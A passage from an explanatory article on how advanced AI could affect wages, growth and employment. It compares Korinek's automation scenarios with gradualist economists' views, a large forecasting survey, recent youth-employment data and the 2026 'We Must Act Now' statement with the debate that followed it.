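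In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is unchanged, but a large share of it shifts from cognitive occupations to others. Cognitive occupations as a group earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, and the other occupations gain nearly as much as the cognitive group loses. Capital owners receive almost the entire increase in GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive group's income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. They say compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent.

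Tabarrok thinks this makes the problem look too hard. A retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse if a young person becomes a nurse instead of an accountant. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood propose. At a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar of tax shifted would eventually save workers 55 cents, because owners of capital would do more than half of the consuming.

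His argument about retirement and new entrants is persuasive over a decade, though he admits they would not help much by 2030. His precedents for compensation are weaker. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, but that was an emergency measure. Britain's payment of about 5 percent of GDP after it abolished slavery was a one-time settlement, and it went to the slaveowners.

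Tabarrok also extended the three scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to labor. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. In the extreme scenario, the gains of builders and cooks keep total labor income level, and capable robots would threaten those gains.

The model also leaves out falling demand. Unemployed people spend less, which can lead other firms to lay off workers. It also omits the pay cut that workers may take when they move to an occupation where they lack experience. Both omissions make the extreme scenario look milder than it might be.

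### If AI also automates research

AI adds little to growth through research in these scenarios. The share of GDP that goes to research is the same with or without AI, so an economy that AI has made 5 percent larger does about 5 percent more research, which might raise yearly productivity growth from 1.00 to 1.05 percent. Korinek and colleagues also choose the pace of AI progress as an input, so any acceleration from AI systems building better AI systems has to be included in that input.

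Korinek's other recent work gives this acceleration a much larger role. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find as science advances, but growth keeps accelerating if the two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome this.

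In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output then approaches infinity within six years. Korinek told Cole that full automation of AI research might bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". Both periods start when AI already does all of this research, so neither is a forecast of when an explosion would happen.

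Restrepo also models AI that does science, but growth doesn't explode, because compute in his model grows at a fixed rate whatever AI discovers. His formulas imply that wages keep growing, because new knowledge makes each unit of compute more productive and the wage rises with the value of the compute that a worker replaces. For example, if compute grew by 30 percent a year and ideas became harder to find at roughly the rate economists have estimated, output would grow by about 40 percent a year and wages by about 10 percent. Workers would get richer quickly even as labor's share shrank toward zero.

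Explosive growth does not always help workers in these models. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data improves machines and lets them take over more tasks. If automation eventually becomes complete and capital can accumulate, output explodes while wages stagnate in the long run.

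## Why do most economists expect less, and how have they received the dissent?

Economists who expect gradual change mostly argue that years pass between a technology's arrival and its effect on wages. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, thinks the debate dwells too much on what AI can do. In the New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer, she pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. Companies had videoconferencing for years before the pandemic made them use it.

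### The case for gradual change

A company that buys AI still has to work out how to use it, redesign procedures, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and win over a cautious IT department. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity. AI also needs power plants, data centers and chips, which take years to build.

However, *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) cites research showing that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But a firm can use AI every day without reorganizing anything around it. Korinek accepts that adoption takes time, but in his model with Suh, slow adoption only postpones the wage collapse that full automation brings.

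Jobs also combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. The Chicago Booth Review article draws on *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, and its main example is radiology. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since become common in medical imaging, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 products. Yet there is now a shortage of radiologists, who also check scans against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An aging population explains part of the shortage, so the shortage doesn't prove that AI created work for radiologists. But it does show that a forecast about an occupation can be badly wrong if it considers only one of the occupation's tasks.

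Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks some of these bundles can be split up quite easily. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He says AI can't do the meetings, speeches and testimony that make up most of the chair's job. But he thinks that, under the direction of senior economists, it could do 95 percent of the job he held there years earlier as a junior staffer, writing memos and tracking data. If he is right, an employer can give the human tasks to a few people and leave the rest to machines. This is one man's judgment about an unusual office, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. Furman replied that "unrealistic denials" of the risks could make them harder to face.

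Gradualists can also point to a long record of false alarms. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. New occupations kept appearing instead, and the MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues have found that the new expertise these occupations require pays well. This record is a better guide to today's AI than to the kind that worries Korinek, which could do the new jobs too.

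Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has made one of the smallest estimates of AI's effect on output. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That comes to about 0.7 percent over a decade. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 points a year.

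Like Korinek, Acemoglu used a task-based model. His 2024 estimate is small because he judged that most tasks AI could affect were worth little, or that AI couldn't yet do them reliably. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, made different assumptions about adoption and about which tasks are profitable to automate, and got between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that Acemoglu has since said recent advances made him more worried about near-term disruption. His estimate doesn't contradict Korinek and Suh's result, because he assumed modest use of limited AI rather than machines that can do everything.

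### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues tried to find out whether economists disagree about AI or about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and forecast the economy under each:

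- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant, and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The "overall" column gives economists' forecasts when they include all their uncertainty about AI.

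| | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

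Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall anyway as the population ages. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2 percent in 2050 if AI progress is slow, so AI accounts for about 4 of the roughly 7 points lost if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues describe AI's share as about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs.

These are large changes, but far smaller than those Korinek and Suh simulate. In their AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year, while the median economist expects 3.5 percent even with AI that outperforms people at most things. The economists also expect the typical household's income to rise slowly, by about 0.8 percent a year, though that income includes more than wages.

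There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In the rapid scenario, economists' 80 percent range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent.

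Rapid progress in this survey falls short of full automation, since AI is better than people at most tasks but not all. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could delay AI's use. An economist could therefore forecast 55 percent participation and still accept that wages would collapse if no task required a person. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can start falling well before that point, so different definitions don't fully explain the gap between their results and the survey's.

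### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, had argued that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, rather than about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in the economists' forecasts.

The economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities. Two economists disagree about economic effects if both give rapid progress a 10 percent chance, but one thinks it would bring 3 percent growth and the other 5 percent. They disagree about capabilities if both expect 5 percent growth from rapid progress but give it different probabilities. Disagreement about economic effects makes up 16.1 percent of the variance in forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, and disagreement about capabilities only 0.3 percent. For labor force participation in 2050, the figures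 are 39.7 and 0.2 percent. Most of the remaining variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

If this is right, better AI won't settle the argument by itself, because economists could agree on what work AI can do and still disagree about how it would affect wages.

The contrast is probably too sharp. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is likelier as disagreement about economics. Economists differ widely on this, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability of between 17 and 60 percent. Respondents may also have imagined different machines under the same label, particularly robots, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. But the raw forecasts for a single scenario still differ substantially. Assuming rapid progress, the middle half of the economists put annual growth by 2030 between 2.9 and 4.5 percent.

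The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and the final group of economists included only two from their list of well-known names. Participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Respondents also saw historical data as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts toward the past.

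A smaller poll had a similar result. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth.

In the larger survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining, more than any other policy. Only 37 percent supported a universal basic income, and 14 percent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. The preference for retraining assumes there will be jobs to retrain for, which Korinek doubts.

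### The jobs data to late 2026

*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. A rate that low rules out mass unemployment for now, but it could hide damage to a small group, and it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work.

The best-known sign of damage comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations by their exposure to AI, or how much of their work it could affect. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore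 about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

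Critics have blamed the gap on high interest rates or earlier overhiring by technology companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it appeared before people used generative AI widely, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment also fell, but that the decline had no link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

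Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors on the 2026 scenarios paper, sees no significant effect from AI on the labor market as a whole. In July 2026 he reported that unemployment had not risen more for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than for other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this with chief executive Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

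McCrory's finding and Brynjolfsson's can both be true. An average over all ages can hide a decline among the youngest workers, and a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job. That would make sense if young people were moving into less exposed occupations, though neither study shows that they are.

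Measures of exposure also differ. Anthropic counts tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work, giving more weight to automated use. Other measures rely on experts' judgments of what AI could do. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differed most for jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

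None of this evidence shows what would happen under full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they fall, and workers who compete with machines keep their jobs at lower pay. Korinek and the gradualists would both expect low unemployment in 2026, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right about a later stage.

### From outlier to open letter

In April 2026 the New York Times called Korinek an outlier for considering that AI might become better than people at every task. He told the newspaper that his colleagues' reluctance to discuss such scenarios was "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea".

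The same story described a change of tone among economists. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago had been skeptical when ChatGPT came out but changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through problems step by step. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that AI had not yet hit the labor market, "but I think it's coming". Most of their colleagues still saw little evidence of disruption but had begun to worry that governments weren't ready for it.

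The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of American economists' new work, had already hosted the 2025 conference on transformative AI and issued a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. The conference and its volume of papers show that economists now consider the question respectable, though not that they accept Korinek's answer.

On July 13, 2026, a much larger group of more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement organized by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham. The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore study the subject and build institutions to steer AI toward complementing people. Within days,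 nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

An economist who thought such a transformation had a one-in-twenty chance could honestly sign the statement. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk, alongside major gains in living standards, but doesn't mention a collapse in wages. Even the organizers stressed how little they could predict. "We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said in the official announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Lichtenberg's article in Fortune mistakenly credited the remark to Korinek.

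Acemoglu signed for his own reasons. He said he could not have signed the first version, and he helped revise it. He wanted companies to redirect AI toward helping workers, because he sees the pursuit of AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In an October exchange, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" and argued that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction. The economist Joshua Gans objected to another of Acemoglu's proposals, confining AI to safe uses, because he thinks it would stop the experiments through which people discover what AI is good for.

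John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution rejected the statement outright, objecting that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wrote that nobody steered the development of the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Korinek, though not replying to Cochrane, defended acting early in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement: "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years.

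The economics blogger Noah Smith also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) complained that the text named no policies, so signers would seem to endorse whatever the organizers proposed later. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the post, called this "a very fair point". It is fair, since the organizers got so many people to agree by keeping the text vague. One of Brynjolfsson's co-authors also refused to sign the statement and published an edited version of it in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

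On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith also argued that steering AI is close to impossible because inventors can't tell in advance whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt couldn't have predicted this for the steam engine, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Smith thinks a panel of experts would do no better and might make things worse, at a time when employment rates are about where they were before ChatGPT.

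This is a strong objection to Acemoglu's program but a weaker one to Korinek's, because preparing a tax or a basic income in case wages fall doesn't require anyone to guess which inventions will complement workers. Stable jobs data are also a weak argument against such preparation, since the purpose is to be ready before the data change. But the statement calls for steering as well as study, and its signatories have not agreed on what steering would involve. Smith said he would consider signing if the organizers made their proposals specific.
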